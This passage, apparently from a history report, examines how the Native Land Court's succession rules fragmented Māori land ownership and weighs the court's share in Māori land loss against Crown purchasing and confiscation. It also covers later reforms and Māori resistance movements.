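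Colonial judges were able to consider whether claimants had lived on the land as well as their ancestry. In December 1866 the Compensation Court heard claims to confiscated land on the coast north-west of Whanganui. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Compensation Judgments*, the judge accepted 119 claimants. Forty of them had lived on and cultivated the land until recently, and each received the value of a full share. The other 79 had long been absent, but they, their parents or their near relatives had owned and occupied the land in 1840, and the judge valued their claims separately. He rejected claims through ancestors where neither the claimant nor the claimant's parents had ever lived there. The case was about compensation, so it is only indirect evidence of how Māori inherited land.

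### The Papakura ruling

Within four months, Fenton decided an inheritance case without asking where anyone lived. In 1863 the Crown had granted 1,120 acres near Papakura, south of Auckland, to Ihaka Takaanini Te Tihi. He died the next year without a valid will, leaving a daughter, Erina, and two sons, Te Wirihana and Ihaka. His widow asked the court to recognise her and the children as his successors. His cousin Heta Te Tihi and other members of the tribe opposed her.

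The Native Lands Act 1865 required the court to decide who should inherit "according to law, as nearly as it can be reconciled with Native custom". Fenton took this to mean that English law applied unless it would be very repugnant to Māori. He thought it would be "highly prejudicial" to let tribal tenure return on land that already had a lawful title. He said the court had a duty to introduce English rules of descent as fast as it could "without violently shocking Maori prejudices". He therefore rejected the tribe's claim.

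English law would then have given the whole estate to the heir-at-law, normally the eldest son. Fenton thought Māori would find this unjust, so he gave the three children equal shares as tenants in common.

English law and Māori custom each limited the number of owners. English law kept an estate whole by leaving out the younger children, while Māori custom let many descendants claim land but expected them to use it. Fenton's ruling had neither limit. All the children inherited, and they and their own children would remain owners even if they never visited the land.

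The ruling was only one cause of fragmentation. It concerned a Crown grant to one man, and Parliament changed the wording of the succession law several times afterwards. But judges still decided what counted as custom. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Māori Custom and Values in New Zealand Law* quotes a 1910 opinion by Justice Chapman, who thought many of the court's succession customs must have had little to do with older Māori ideas. By 1960 the court's settled practice was to pass an owner's land to the children or, if there were none, back to the parent it had come from and down to that parent's other descendants.

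Māori would not have accepted strict English inheritance as an alternative. In 1881 Parliament told the court to follow the colony's general law for some freehold land, but it reversed the change the next year after strong Māori objections. A better alternative was the *ōhākī*, a dying person's spoken declaration of who should have what. It could have let a family leave its land to the child who farmed it. The appellate court recognised the practice for Māori freehold land in 1895, but Parliament abolished it within the year. Owners could still make written wills, but the court divided the land of those who did not.

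### The arithmetic

If a block starts with *n* owners, and each owner has *k* heirs who inherit equally, then after *g* generations it has *n* × *k*^*g* owners. A 1,000-acre block with ten original owners and four heirs per owner would have 640 owners after three generations, with an average share of about 1.6 acres.

| Generations after the first owners | Owners | Acres per owner |
|---|---|---|
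| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 160 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 640 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 0.39 |

The number of first owners also affects the size of later shares. If a memorial of ownership had listed 100 people instead of ten, the fourth generation would have 25,600 owners, with about 190 square yards each. By listing everyone, the 1873 Act corrected the injustice of the ten-owner rule, but it also made shares smaller from the start.

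The formula usually overestimates the number of owners because it assumes that every owner has heirs and that nobody marries a co-owner. Suppose one owner in five dies childless and their land goes to siblings who already have shares. Each generation is then 3.2 times the size of the last instead of four times, and the fourth has about 1,050 owners. Marriage between owners has a larger effect. If every owner married another owner, each couple's four children would replace two owners rather than one, and there would be only 160 owners after four generations. A whole community is unlikely to marry this way, but Walter notes that Māori families did use marriage alliances to protect and keep land.

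The formula also covers only one block, although people inherit from both parents. Imagine that everyone in the first generation has 100 acres in one block, that every couple has four children, and that no couple's blocks overlap. A child then has shares in two blocks, a grandchild in four, and a great-great-grandchild in sixteen, with 0.39 acres in each and 6.25 acres altogether. The total fell only because the population grew, but it is spread over sixteen blocks, in shares too small to farm, because children inherit equally from both parents.

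Finally, the formula counts everyone entitled to a share, whether or not the court has recorded them. If a family never applies to the court after a death, the dead person's name stays on the title, and the official list has fewer names than there are living people with a claim.

### The count in 2025

The Māori Land Court's *Māori Land Update* (2025) reports 27,703 titles to Māori freehold land in June 2025, covering about 1.41 million hectares. Māori freehold land is land whose customary title the court has converted and which remains under its jurisdiction. Only 39 titles, covering 1,204 hectares, were still customary land.

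The update also shows which blocks have a trust, incorporation or similar body to manage them. This count covers slightly more blocks. The last column of the table divides the average area by the average number of owners.

| | Blocks | Share of total area | Average size | Average owners | Area per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a management body | 11,711 | 86% | 108.55 ha | 211 | 0.51 ha |
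| Without one | 16,470 | 14% | 12.88 ha | 41 | 0.31 ha |
| All blocks | 28,181 | 100% | 52.64 ha | 111 | 0.47 ha |

There were about 3.1 million ownership records. (The update prints the total as 3,136.458, but the averages show that the point should be a comma.) Each record is an entry on a title, so someone with shares in twenty blocks appears twenty times. Boast writes that most Māori now own tiny shares in a large number of blocks, and that some of these shares have no monetary value.

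At the average density, a block of 1,000 acres would have about 850 owners. That is a third of the formula's figure for the fourth generation, although more than four generations have probably passed since the court's early titles. Childless owners, marriages between owners, unrecorded successions, partitions and sales would all help to explain the gap.

### What many owners could not do

Getting every owner's consent was already hard when the court first listed them, and it became harder with each generation. Suppose the block in the example has 640 owners, and a hundred of them have died with no recorded successors. Nobody can sign for those shares until the court decides who inherits them. A relative who wants to build a house on the block needs the agreement of people she has never met, some of whom may not know they own anything there.

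Borrowing also became harder, because one owner's share of an acre and a half is too little to secure a useful loan.

Owners also had to pay rates, the yearly tax that local councils charged on land. If the rates on the block were £50 a year, each of 2,560 owners would owe less than fivepence, and finding each one would cost the council more than that. An owner who paid the whole bill would have little hope of recovering the money from the rest. Unpaid rates could build up on land that earned nothing. Leasing the block to a farmer would cover the bill, and selling it would end the owners' liability for rates, so owners came under pressure to do one or the other even when no buyer was trying to divide them.

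Parliament could make decisions easier by no longer requiring all owners to agree, but then a minority could sell everyone's land. Hohepa and Williams object to the quorum rules in a 1967 Act, which let a minority of owners hold a valid meeting and a majority of those present sell the land. If a quarter of 640 owners with equal shares were enough for a meeting, 160 could meet and 81 of them could sell the land of all 640. They point out that under the general law, all joint owners had to agree to a sale.

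### Consolidation

Āpirana Ngata, a Ngāti Porou politician and lawyer who helped prepare the Native Land Act 1909, promoted consolidation as a remedy. Officials valued each family's scattered shares across a district, and the family exchanged them for land of equal value in one or a few places. In the earlier example, a person with 0.39 acres in each of sixteen blocks could exchange them for a single 6.25-acre piece, and several relatives could combine their pieces into a farm.

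Consolidation dealt directly with scattered ownership, and no owner had to end up with land worth less than before. But it did not change the inheritance rule, so the new holdings began to divide as soon as their owners died. If each owner had four heirs, a holding with one owner would have 256 after four generations. Consolidation schemes also required families to give up their legal connection with most of the places their ancestors had used. Outsiders could take part too, as the Crown did in Te Urewera with the shares it had bought from individuals.

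Families can disagree about these exchanges decades later. According to *Maori Land* (2025), a legal blog post, the Māori Land Court refused to amend a 1960s consolidation agreement at Tokaanu, at the southern end of Lake Taupō. The agreement had also allowed the Catholic Church to obtain an interest in local Māori land.

### Compulsory purchase of small shares

The Māori Affairs Act 1953 was harsher. When an owner died, the court first combined whatever shares it could. If an heir would still receive an interest worth less than £25, which was "uneconomic" under the Act, the court had to transfer it to the Māori Trustee, an official who administered land and money for Māori. Unless the Trustee declined the interest, the Trustee paid the heir the value the court had set, whether or not the heir wanted to sell.

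This removed names from titles, but the cut-off made it arbitrary. Suppose a woman dies with a share worth £80, and her children own nothing else in the block. If she has three children, each inherits about £27 worth and keeps it. If she has four, each would inherit £20 worth, and the Trustee can buy them all out.

The rule could also end every family's ownership in a block. If the 1,000 acres were worth £10,000, each of the 160 owners in the second generation would have a share worth £62 10s. After they died, each of their 640 heirs would have a share worth a little under £16. The Trustee could then buy every share, and the block would again have a single owner.

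The Trustee did not hold the purchased land for the people who had lost it. The Law Commission explains that the Trustee could sell it to other Māori or Māori organisations, and that income from it went into a general fund, which paid for Māori education and other purposes but also for the Trustee's staff. The purchases might benefit Māori in general, but they took land from the people who had owned the smallest shares.

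The money was also poor compensation for what many of them had lost. Owning even a small share showed that a person belonged to a place, and it affected the family's standing on its marae, the community's meeting ground. Hohepa and Williams argue that the purchases ended many people's genealogical connection with their land and their children's right to inherit it. People left without any land had only the marae and the burial ground to show that they belonged there.

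Parliament widened the Trustee's power in 1967 and abolished that power in 1974. The Trustee later returned some of the shares to the former owners' descendants, but nobody had kept a record of the descendants, and some of the land was no longer available to return.

### The 1967 Act

Officials in the 1960s expected Māori to move to the cities and need houses more than rural land. The Māori Affairs Amendment Act 1967 was supposed to make Māori land more like other New Zealanders' property. It widened compulsory purchase and moved some blocks from the Māori Land Court's records to the general land register without asking the owners. One estimate was that 15,000 parcels might be affected, though officials applied the law unevenly. Owners of the transferred land could deal with it more freely, but the court no longer protected them against unwise sales, and creditors could take the land if an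 owner went bankrupt.

The Act also put Māori inheritance under the general law for deaths from April 1968. If a married owner died without a will, the surviving spouse received the first $12,000 of the estate and a share of the rest. Māori land had low official values, so the spouse often received all of it. This could slow fragmentation, since one widow might go on the title instead of four children. But she might belong to another tribe or not be Māori, and she could leave the land to a second husband or to his children. In *Re Kaata (Cotter)*, the Māori Land Court found no lawful way to return land from a widow's estate to her late husband's blood relatives.

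Parliament ended a spouse's automatic right to inherit in 1975. Owners could still leave land to anyone by will until the 1993 Māori Land Act, which restored inheritance by descent and generally limited a husband or wife to an interest for life. Māori told the Law Commission at its meetings that the 1967 Act had been disastrous and had brought very little benefit.

The Commission found that when families tried to buy back shares that had gone to outsiders, the holders often refused to sell at a price the family could afford. A tiny share cost almost nothing to keep, so the holder could wait until the family was desperate enough to pay more than the share was worth. The Commission raised the possibility of reviving compulsory purchase, which had once dispossessed these families, so that relatives who together owned more than 80 per cent of a block could buy out small shares held by outsiders.

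### Family trusts

Families can now put their shares into a whānau trust. Suppose a grandmother puts her shares in sixteen blocks into one trust. When she dies, the court does not have to divide them among her four children and later among sixteen grandchildren. The trustees hold the shares together and use the income for her descendants. In the formula, *k* falls from four to one for the shares in the trust, so they stop adding owners to the title. The Māori Land Court counted 12,247 of these trusts in 2025.

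This arrangement is a great improvement on compulsory purchase because no descendant has to lose their connection with the land. But a trust does not recover shares the family has already lost or combine scattered shares into one piece of land. A trust that holds only some of a block's shares also cannot manage the whole block. The owners need a separate management body for that, and in 2025 more than half of all blocks had none. In Northland, the worst-off region, 73 per cent had none.

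Individual descendants also give up some control, because they no longer have a share of their own to sell or leave to a chosen child. The Law Commission noted that some Māori preferred individual ownership, which their families had practised for generations. It also expected trusts to have disputes much like those over inheritance. Trustees may favour one branch of a family, or disagree about whether a widow or an informally adopted child should benefit. They must also decide how much to help relatives who live elsewhere, who may need it more than those still on the land.

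## How much land was lost, and how much of the loss was due to the court?

Māori had lost about two-thirds of New Zealand's land area before the Native Land Court opened, and have since lost about 85 per cent of the rest. The Crown bought most of the land lost since then, as it had before 1865. The court's contribution is hard to isolate because it began work during a war, when the government was confiscating land and settlers were arriving in large numbers.

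### Māori land since 1840

New Zealand covers about 66 million acres, and nearly all of it was Māori land in 1840. In 1862, J. C. Richmond counted 22.6 million acres in the North Island as unsold, about a third of the country. This agrees with Boast's estimate that the Crown had acquired about two-thirds before the court existed.

The most detailed figures for the following half-century come from Thomas Fisher, under-secretary of the Native Department. His statement to the Native Minister appears as the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Native Lands in the North Island* (1911). Fisher started with an official count from 1891 and subtracted all the land Māori sold over the next twenty years.

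| Year | Māori land | Share of New Zealand | Area counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Nearly 66 million acres | Nearly all | Whole country |
| 1862 | 22.6 million acres | 34% | North Island |
| 1891 | 10.8 million acres | 16% | North Island |
| 1911 | 7.1 million acres | 11% | North Island |
| 1920 | About 5.3 million acres | 8% | Whole country |
| 2025 | 3.5 million acres | 5% | Whole country |

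The area for 1920 is calculated from the 8 per cent given in Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*, a page on a government website for Māori landowners. The 2025 figure is the Māori Land Court's count, which covers only land with the legal status of Māori land. It leaves out ordinary land that Māori own, including blocks that officials moved to the general land register under the 1967 Act. Some of the apparent loss since 1967 was therefore a change of legal status.

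Fisher's total for 1911 has a different weakness. He subtracted only sales, so he missed any land that the government had taken in other ways. The Lands Department's figure for the same date was about 100,000 acres higher because it had not counted completed but unregistered sales. Neither problem changes the overall picture.

Māori families were using much less land than they owned. Fisher estimated that in 1911 the owners themselves profitably occupied about 500,000 acres, or 7 per cent of their land in the North Island. They or their trustees had leased out about 3.4 million acres. Another 3.1 million acres were unoccupied. Nearly two-thirds of this unoccupied land was in Te Urewera, around Lake Taupō and in neighbouring districts, and much of it was steep or covered in pumice. Fisher warned people who complained about huge areas of idle Māori land that most of it was generally considered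 unfit for settlement except as large grazing runs.

### Converted land and sold land

Newspapers sometimes report that 19 million acres were under customary title in 1865 and that more than 18 million of them had been converted by 1909. The 18 million figure is the 19 million minus the 490,752 acres that Fisher said were still customary land in 1909. The 19 million may be J. C. Richmond's total minus the confiscated land. Historians usually put the confiscations at a little over three million acres, which would leave about 19 million.

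These figures are plausible, but they measure how much land changed its form of title. In 1911 Māori still owned about 6.9 million acres of North Island land that had been through the court or a similar process. If 18.5 million acres had lost their customary title, Māori had lost about 11.6 million of them. Reading "18 million acres converted" as "18 million acres lost" therefore overstates the loss by more than half.

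The court worked quickly at first. Boast cites a report by Fenton that the court had issued titles to 5,013,839 acres by June 1872. It continued investigating land on a large scale until about 1900, when uninvestigated land began to run out. By 1891 Māori owners held title to just over eight million unsold acres, three-quarters of all their land in the North Island.

Sales could come years after conversion. Between 1891 and 1911, about 2.6 million acres were converted from customary title, but Māori sold 3.7 million acres. At least 1.1 million of the acres they sold must therefore have been converted before 1891.

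### Purchase, confiscation and public works

Boast estimates that the Crown acquired about four million hectares in the North Island between 1870 and 1928, and that private buyers acquired perhaps 1.5 to 2 million, a figure he considers much less certain. Combined with the totals above, his estimates give a rough account of land loss across the country since 1840.

| What happened to the land | Million acres | Share of New Zealand |
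|---|---|---|
| Left Māori ownership by 1862, mostly by Crown purchase | 43 | 66% |
| Crown acquisitions in the North Island, 1870–1928 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Private purchases in the North Island, 1870–1928 | 3.7–4.9 | 6–7% |
| Confiscation, public works, other purchases and changes of status | 4.3–5.5 | 7–8% |
| Māori land in 2025 | 3.5 | 5% |

The fourth row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes any errors in them. It still limits how much of the loss confiscation could explain. Even if all 5.5 million acres had been confiscated, purchases after 1870 would have covered at least two and a half times as much land.

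The government confiscated land mainly under the New Zealand Settlements Act 1863. The largest areas were in Waikato and Taranaki, and the government took land from some tribes that had fought on its side as well as from those it called rebels. Much of the land later went back to Māori, though not always to the same people. At Tauranga the government returned a large area and soon bought much of it back from a group of chiefs, so an account like the one above could count that land as either confiscated or purchased.

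A national average means little for the people whose land was confiscated, because confiscation took fertile land from whole districts within a few years without requiring any owner's signature.

Public works caused smaller losses over a longer period. Boast reports that the authorities often took Māori land rather than European land for roads and other works, because Māori owners had less political influence. In many cases the law did not require compensation. When it did, the amount was often low because undeveloped land had a low official value. Compensation improved only in the 1970s.

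### Would the land have gone anyway?

The Crown had bought most of the country without a court, so it might have bought the rest the same way. It was also the main buyer after the court was set up. Boast estimates that it bought between two-thirds and three-quarters of the land sold from 1870 to 1928, so he stresses Crown purchasing more than older histories did.

But the earlier purchases are a poor guide to what would have happened in the North Island. Most of the land the Crown bought before 1865 was in the South Island, where few Māori lived. In the North Island, which covers about 28 million acres, Māori had given up only about a fifth of the land by 1862. By then the Waitara purchase had led to war.

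North Island Māori lost an average of about 250,000 acres a year between 1840 and 1862. From 1870 to 1928, on Boast's estimates, buyers acquired between 235,000 and 255,000 acres a year. The pace was about the same under the court, though the Crown might have expected its purchases to slow because the communities most willing to sell had presumably sold first. The Crown now had far more money than in the 1840s and the support of more settlers, who outnumbered Māori by more than fifteen to one by 1901. It also no longer needed a community's agreement to buy land. The averages cannot show which of these changes kept purchases from slowing.

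The yearly figures for Crown purchases help separate the court's role from the Crown's. Fisher's statement records 3,192,399 acres bought between 1891 and 1911 for £1,010,080, or about six shillings and fourpence an acre. Private buyers bought only 499,882 acres, because Parliament prohibited private sales for most of that time. The Crown completed three-quarters of its purchases in the nine years to March 1900. After Parliament tried to give Māori Land Boards control over sales, the Crown's purchases fell from 206,954 acres in 1900–01 to 3,855 in 1905–06. The Crown resumed buying in 1907 and acquired 267,256 acres in a single year.

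The court sat throughout this period, and nearly all the titles already listed individual owners. If those titles had been enough to cause sales, purchases would not have almost stopped. The decision to buy, and the money to do it, determined when the land was sold. The yearly figures record completed purchases, so they lag somewhat behind the buying, but the lag cannot explain a fall of 98 per cent.

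The titles mattered more to whether a community could refuse to sell. In 1909 Parliament required owners to decide on sales at publicly notified meetings. The government exempted itself from this rule in 1913, and by 1921 officials were explaining that they had bought from individuals because owners would not agree to sell at meetings.

### Four districts compared

The districts themselves provide a rough test, because title and Crown buying did not always arrive together.

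| District and period | Form of title | Main buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Island, 1844–64 | Custom | Crown | Nearly all sold |
| Waitomo County, 1891–1911 | Individual shares | Crown | Māori rateable land down to 40% of the county |
| East Cape to Ōpōtiki, about 1905–11 | Mostly court titles by 1911 | Few sales | About 478,000 acres still in Māori ownership |
| Te Urewera, 1910–21 | Individual shares | Crown | 53% of the reserve sold |

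Waitomo County was part of the King Country, a large district that its tribes had kept closed to settlers. In 1891 the court had barely begun there and the whole county was Māori land. Twenty years later the county council's roll showed 262,553 acres of rateable Māori land, out of about 658,560 acres in the county. The owners had leased or sold 195,000 of those rateable acres to Europeans, which left about a tenth of the county in the names of Māori owners. The roll covered only land liable for rates, so Māori may have held somewhat more.

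Along the coast between Ōpōtiki and the Waiapu River, by East Cape, however, nearly 300,000 acres had still not been through the court in about 1905. Māori then had the land surveyed into tribal subdivisions, and the court dealt with all but about 90,000 acres within six years. In 1911 the New Zealand House of Representatives paper still recorded an almost unbroken block of Māori land along the coast. The owners had leased 141,607 acres of it and occupied about 68,000 themselves.

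This is evidence that communities could put land through the court and keep it, but six years is a short time, and the coast was hard to reach. Communities there might have lost more land if the Crown had been buying as it did in the King Country.

In Te Urewera, by contrast, the Crown bought more than half the reserve from owners listed by special commissioners rather than by the Native Land Court. This kind of purchase therefore did not require a court. The buyer needed named owners who could each sell individually, and any official body could list them.

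Iwi with a large proportion of arable land generally lost a larger proportion of their territory, according to *Land Loss, Historic Trauma and the Intergenerational Transmission of Wellbeing* (Thom, 2021), which compared iwi using maps of Māori land at different dates and of its suitability for farming. The land laws cannot explain this difference, because they were the same almost everywhere. Settlers and the government wanted good farmland, and the form of title made it easier for them to get it.

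### What historians blame

The most famous criticism of the court comes from the anthropologist Hugh Kawharu, who called it "a veritable engine of destruction for any tribe's tenure of land, anywhere" in *Maori Land Tenure* (1977). Gilling adapted the phrase for the title of his survey. By tenure, Kawharu meant the way a tribe held its land, and on that point he is hard to fault, since the court ended customary title to nearly all the remaining Māori land. Even the tribes that sold nothing ended up with a list of owners in place of customary title. The phrase is less accurate as an explanation of how Māori lost the land, because a community could lose its form of tenure and still keep its land, as people near East Cape did.

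David Williams argues in his 1999 history of the court, *Te Kooti Tango Whenua* (The Land-Taking Court), that it was an instrument of a government policy to acquire Māori land and break up tribal ownership. T. W. Lewis's 1891 statement that the court's whole object was to enable alienation supports this view.

Boast objects that the judges did not behave like agents of the government. At Tauranga, ministers told the court not to hear cases inside the confiscated area. The judges heard them anyway, and Parliament had to pass special legislation to keep them out. The court and the government also clashed around Gisborne. These disputes are good evidence that the judges were independent. But the government could get what it wanted without telling the judges how to decide cases, because a judge who applied the Native Lands Acts faithfully still issued titles that individuals could sell.

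Stuart Banner, an American legal historian, offers an explanation that depends less on motives. His article *Conquest by Contract* (2000) argues that colonists obtained land and wealth from Māori by controlling how the land market worked. Māori agreed to sales both under pre-emption and after 1865, but under rules they had not written. Under pre-emption, they faced a single buyer and so got low prices. After 1865 the law let buyers deal with individuals, who could not easily protect the interests of the group.

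Banner's account fits the figures better than one that blames the court alone. It covers both the two-thirds of the country that the Crown bought before 1865 and the later purchases. It also accounts for the 1890s, when the government combined the two disadvantages. Owners of individual shares could not bargain as a group, and for most of the decade they had only one lawful buyer. The account explains less well the confiscations, which did not involve a market, and the differences between districts under the same rules.

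Gaps in the research and records are also reasons to be cautious about any firm verdict. When Gilling wrote in 1994, historians had condemned the court harshly, although none had studied its origins, procedures and effects in detail. Most relied on M. P. K. Sorrenson's research from the 1950s and Ward's from the early 1970s. A fire had destroyed most of the Native Affairs records, and nobody had systematically published the court's decisions. Historians have done a great deal of research since then, much of it for Treaty claims. Still, the best-known cases, such as Heretaunga and Horowhenua, are well documented because people complained about them. A block whose owners received title and kept farming would have left far fewer records.

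It is particularly hard to estimate how much land went to pay for the court itself. In 1908–09 the Crown acquired 21,791 acres through survey liens, three times the 6,935 acres it acquired by other means that year. But the land taken through those liens was less than 1 per cent of the Crown's acquisitions over the twenty years, and the figures for other years do not list liens separately. The figures also leave out land that owners sold to private buyers to pay a surveyor, a lawyer or a storekeeper, and the returns do not distinguish these sales from others.

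A reasonable estimate of the court's effect must therefore be a range. The court was not responsible for the 43 million acres lost by 1862, or for the confiscations. At most, it contributed to the sale of the roughly 14 million acres bought between 1870 and 1928. Some of these sales would have happened under any system, because Māori communities had sold land before the court existed and some people wanted to sell afterwards. Evidence from the owners' meetings and Te Urewera suggests that a substantial proportion of the sales depended on buying from individuals, but nobody can calculate that proportion from the records described here.

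### Individual title without the right to sell

New Zealand's 1865 Act gave land to named individuals and the right to sell it at the same time, so it is difficult to tell whether individual ownership or the right to sell did more harm. United States policy towards Native American reservations partly separated the two.

Between 1887 and 1934 the US government divided millions of acres of tribal land into allotments for individual households. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the law declared the new owners "incompetent" to manage their land affairs, so the government held the legal title in trust. Owners could use their land but needed federal approval to sell or lease it. After 25 years they were supposed to receive full ownership, including the right to sell. Some allotments became fully saleable and others stayed in trust, so both kinds now lie side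 by side.

Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare land use on saleable plots and plots in trust. They compared immediate neighbours so that differences in soil, climate and distance from a town would have little effect. The saleable plots were 13 per cent more likely to be developed and had 35 per cent more land under cultivation.

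This is good evidence that restrictions on sale do harm. In an earlier draft, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) suggested two reasons. An owner who cannot transfer land cannot easily use it as security for a loan, and land that does not pass through ordinary inheritance can end up with many co-owners. Māori faced both problems. The American experience suggests that individual ownership can cause fragmentation even where owners cannot sell.

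But the 35 per cent measures land use, not what the original owners gained from being able to sell. It could even include some effects of their losing the land. If a Native American family sold its allotment to a wealthy farmer who ploughed all of it, cultivation would increase and the family would have no land. The study also compares two forms of individual title, so it cannot show how either would compare with effective tribal ownership.

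The comparison still helps narrow down what went wrong in New Zealand. Without a right to sell, the families would have kept the individual titles of 1865, although the titles would probably have fragmented and been hard to borrow against. But a restriction on sale would have protected the families only as long as the government, which was also the main buyer, chose to keep it.

### The Tribunal's findings and the Crown's concessions

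Since the 2000s, Waitangi Tribunal panels have examined the court's effects district by district. The Gisborne, Hauraki and central North Island panels all found that the Crown had breached the Treaty by imposing a form of title that took control of land away from hapū.

The Tribunal does not try to calculate what proportion of the loss the court caused. E. T. Durie, the Tribunal's chairperson, explained in a foreword to Ward's *National Overview* (1997), a study of Treaty claims across the country, that the Tribunal decides whether the Crown breached the Treaty and recommends how to put right the harm. It does not award damages based on calculated losses, as a court would. Ward's study has separate chapters on the court, Crown purchases, confiscation, surveys and public works, which fairly reflects the number of causes.

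The Crown has accepted much of the criticism. In its 2021 submissions on the Taihape district, Crown Law conceded that individual titles had made tribal land "more susceptible to fragmentation, alienation and partition", and that this had helped to undermine the tribes. The Crown's failure to protect tribal structures was a breach of the Treaty. The Crown had already conceded in other inquiries that there was no effective collective title before 1894.

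The government also acknowledged that it had not consulted Taihape Māori about the Acts of 1862 and 1865, and that they had no choice but to use the court if they wanted to protect their land from other claimants. The court had not always given them adequate notice of cases, and they had sometimes had to sell land to pay its costs. Having to argue against their neighbours and relatives had damaged relationships in ways people still feel. The government also admitted that it "did not always hold" the court to the standards it expected of other courts.

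In these statements, the Crown described only some of the problems as breaches of the Treaty. It presented others, including the distant hearings and the cost of the court, as facts it acknowledged or as burdens on Taihape Māori. The terms "more susceptible" and "contributed" also leave open the possibility that particular sales had other causes. The Crown addressed the court's independence and impartiality separately.

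The court could also cause serious costs and conflict by itself, as it did in the northern part of the Taihape district, where the Crown bought no land in the nineteenth century. People had used this high country mainly for seasonal food gathering, until sheep farming made it valuable. Private leases, partnerships and sales followed, along with years of litigation. Because of mistakes in the court's titles and in surveys, some owners had to protest until Parliament set up a special inquiry in 1886.

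### Links with wellbeing today

Rowan Thom later worked with the economist Arthur Grimes to test whether the loss of land still affects iwi. They mapped what share of its territory each North Island iwi or group of iwi still held at several dates between 1840 and 2017. They compared these shares with 5,548 people's answers to the 2018 wave of Te Kupenga, the government's survey of Māori wellbeing. The study separately considered whether the government had confiscated land from an iwi.

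Iwi that had kept more of their land by 1910 tended to have a larger share of members who spoke Māori well, had recently visited an ancestral marae and considered Māori culture important, though the differences were fairly small. In 1910 an iwi at the 25th percentile for land retention held 6 per cent of its territory, and one at the 75th percentile held 30.7 per cent. That gap was associated with an increase of 1.6 percentage points in the share of members who speak Māori well today, and 2.8 points in the share who had visited a marae in the past year.

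The amount of land an iwi had kept made no significant difference to its smoking rate, but rates were 2.6 percentage points higher among iwi that had suffered confiscation. Grimes told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the effects of such trauma could linger for many generations.

These results cannot show that losing land caused the differences. As Thom had found, iwi with better farmland lost more of it. They probably also had more European neighbours, which could have weakened the Māori language even if they had kept their land. The researchers tested several outcomes against landholdings at several dates, which makes it more likely that some of the links arose by chance. They also did not distinguish between land an iwi sold before the court existed, land the Crown bought share by share, and land that went to private buyers.

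Landholdings in 1890 or 1910 predicted the cultural results better than landholdings at the other dates, and this gives some indication of which losses mattered. By those dates, people had been buying land with court-issued titles for decades, and the iwi that still had much land were mostly on the East Coast and in the centre of the North Island.

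## What did Māori do to resist or reform the system, and what worked?

Māori tried to undo sales, stay out of the court, close whole districts to it, and persuade Parliament to let a community own land as a single body. A few of these efforts kept large areas in Māori ownership for decades. Most lasted only until someone stopped cooperating, a lender called in a debt, or the government resumed buying land.

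### The repudiation movement

Hēnare Matua, a chief from Pōrangahau, led the repudiation movement in Hawke's Bay from the early 1870s. Its members rejected the sales grantees had made under the ten-owner rule and wanted Parliament to abolish the court. Henry Russell, a rich settler, helped pay for the campaign. He also had a political motive, since he was a rival of J. D. Ormond, one of the buyers of Heretaunga. From 1874 the movement had a newspaper, *Te Wananga*.

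The Hawke's Bay Commission of 1873 had no power to cancel a sale, so the movement went to the Supreme Court, with the politician John Sheehan as one of its lawyers. The buyers held deeds signed by the legal owners, and to overturn them the sellers had to prove fraud or a breach of trust in each purchase separately. Many sellers had already lost the money from their sales to creditors. The lawsuits recovered very little land. Sheehan became Native Minister in 1877, but the government he joined kept buying Māori land.

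Matua's own people were in a better position because they had not yet sold, and keeping land out of court was much easier than getting it back from a buyer. Nearly all the province's remaining land that had never been through the court was at Pōrangahau.

### Why a boycott was hard to hold

A boycott could work only if every member of a hapū joined it, along with neighbours who had rival claims, because a single application forced everyone else into court.

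If *n* people could each apply to the court, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in any year, the chance that nobody applies for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With 200 possible applicants and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance for each, a boycott has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 14 per cent chance of lasting ten. This assumes that people decide independently, but a respected chief could make everyone less likely to apply, and a bad harvest could put many of them in debt at once.

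Communities that refused to deal with the court could not prevent a relative from applying to it. But the court normally needed a survey, so they could enforce their refusal by keeping surveyors off their land. This required control of the district, which few communities had after the wars.

### The King Country

The main exception was the King Country (Te Rohe Pōtae), in the west of the North Island. After British troops invaded the Waikato in 1863, the Māori King, Tāwhiao, and many of his followers took refuge there with Ngāti Maniapoto. They closed the district to settlers and government officials, and people who crossed the boundary without permission risked being killed. For nearly twenty years the court could not operate there, and Māori kept almost all the land.

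By the early 1880s the government wanted to run the main railway through the district. The district's leaders were also worried about claims from outside and divided over how far to cooperate. In March 1883 followers of the prophet Te Mahuki seized a government surveyor, Charles Hursthouse, and other Māori freed him. That June, Ngāti Maniapoto and neighbouring tribes petitioned Parliament to let them, rather than the Native Land Court, settle their boundaries, and to protect the land from sale.

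In 1884 Parliament gave them part of what they asked for by banning private purchases in the district. This kept out speculators but left the Crown as the only possible buyer. The tribes agreed to the railway in 1885 and hoped to deal with the whole district inside a single outer boundary. Late that year, however, Ngāti Tūwharetoa applied to the court for their own land around Lake Taupō, part of which lay inside that boundary. They wanted to secure it against other tribes. Their application made it harder for anyone else to stay out of the court, which began hearing the rest of the district at Ōtorohanga in 1886.

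The closed boundary had protected the land very well, but it gave the owners no extra protection once the court arrived. They had asked for a different kind of title but received the ordinary one. The Crown started buying individual shares around 1890, and by 1911 Māori had lost much of Waitomo County.

### Kotahitanga

The Kotahitanga, or unity, movement brought tribes from much of the country together in a Māori parliament. It wanted to abolish the court and have Māori committees control land instead. The parliament first met in June 1892 at Waipatu in Hawke's Bay, the home of Henare Tomoana, one of the ten Heretaunga grantees. It met each year in a different place until 1902. In 1893 Meri Te Tai Mangakāhia asked the parliament to let women vote and sit as members, partly because many Māori women owned land. In the mid-1890s the movement called on Māori to boycott the court.

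The boycott did not stop the Crown from buying large amounts of Māori land in the 1890s. The court had already issued titles to most of the remaining Māori land in the North Island, so a boycott could not keep it in customary ownership. Individual owners could still sell their shares, and the Crown could apply for a partition itself. A boycott in the 1860s would have protected more land if it had held.

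### Four seats in Parliament

Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867. A man needed to own or rent property in his own name to vote in other electorates, which excluded most Māori men because they held land communally. Parliament set up the seats for only five years, expecting the Native Land Court to give Māori the individual titles they needed to join the ordinary rolls. It later made the seats permanent.

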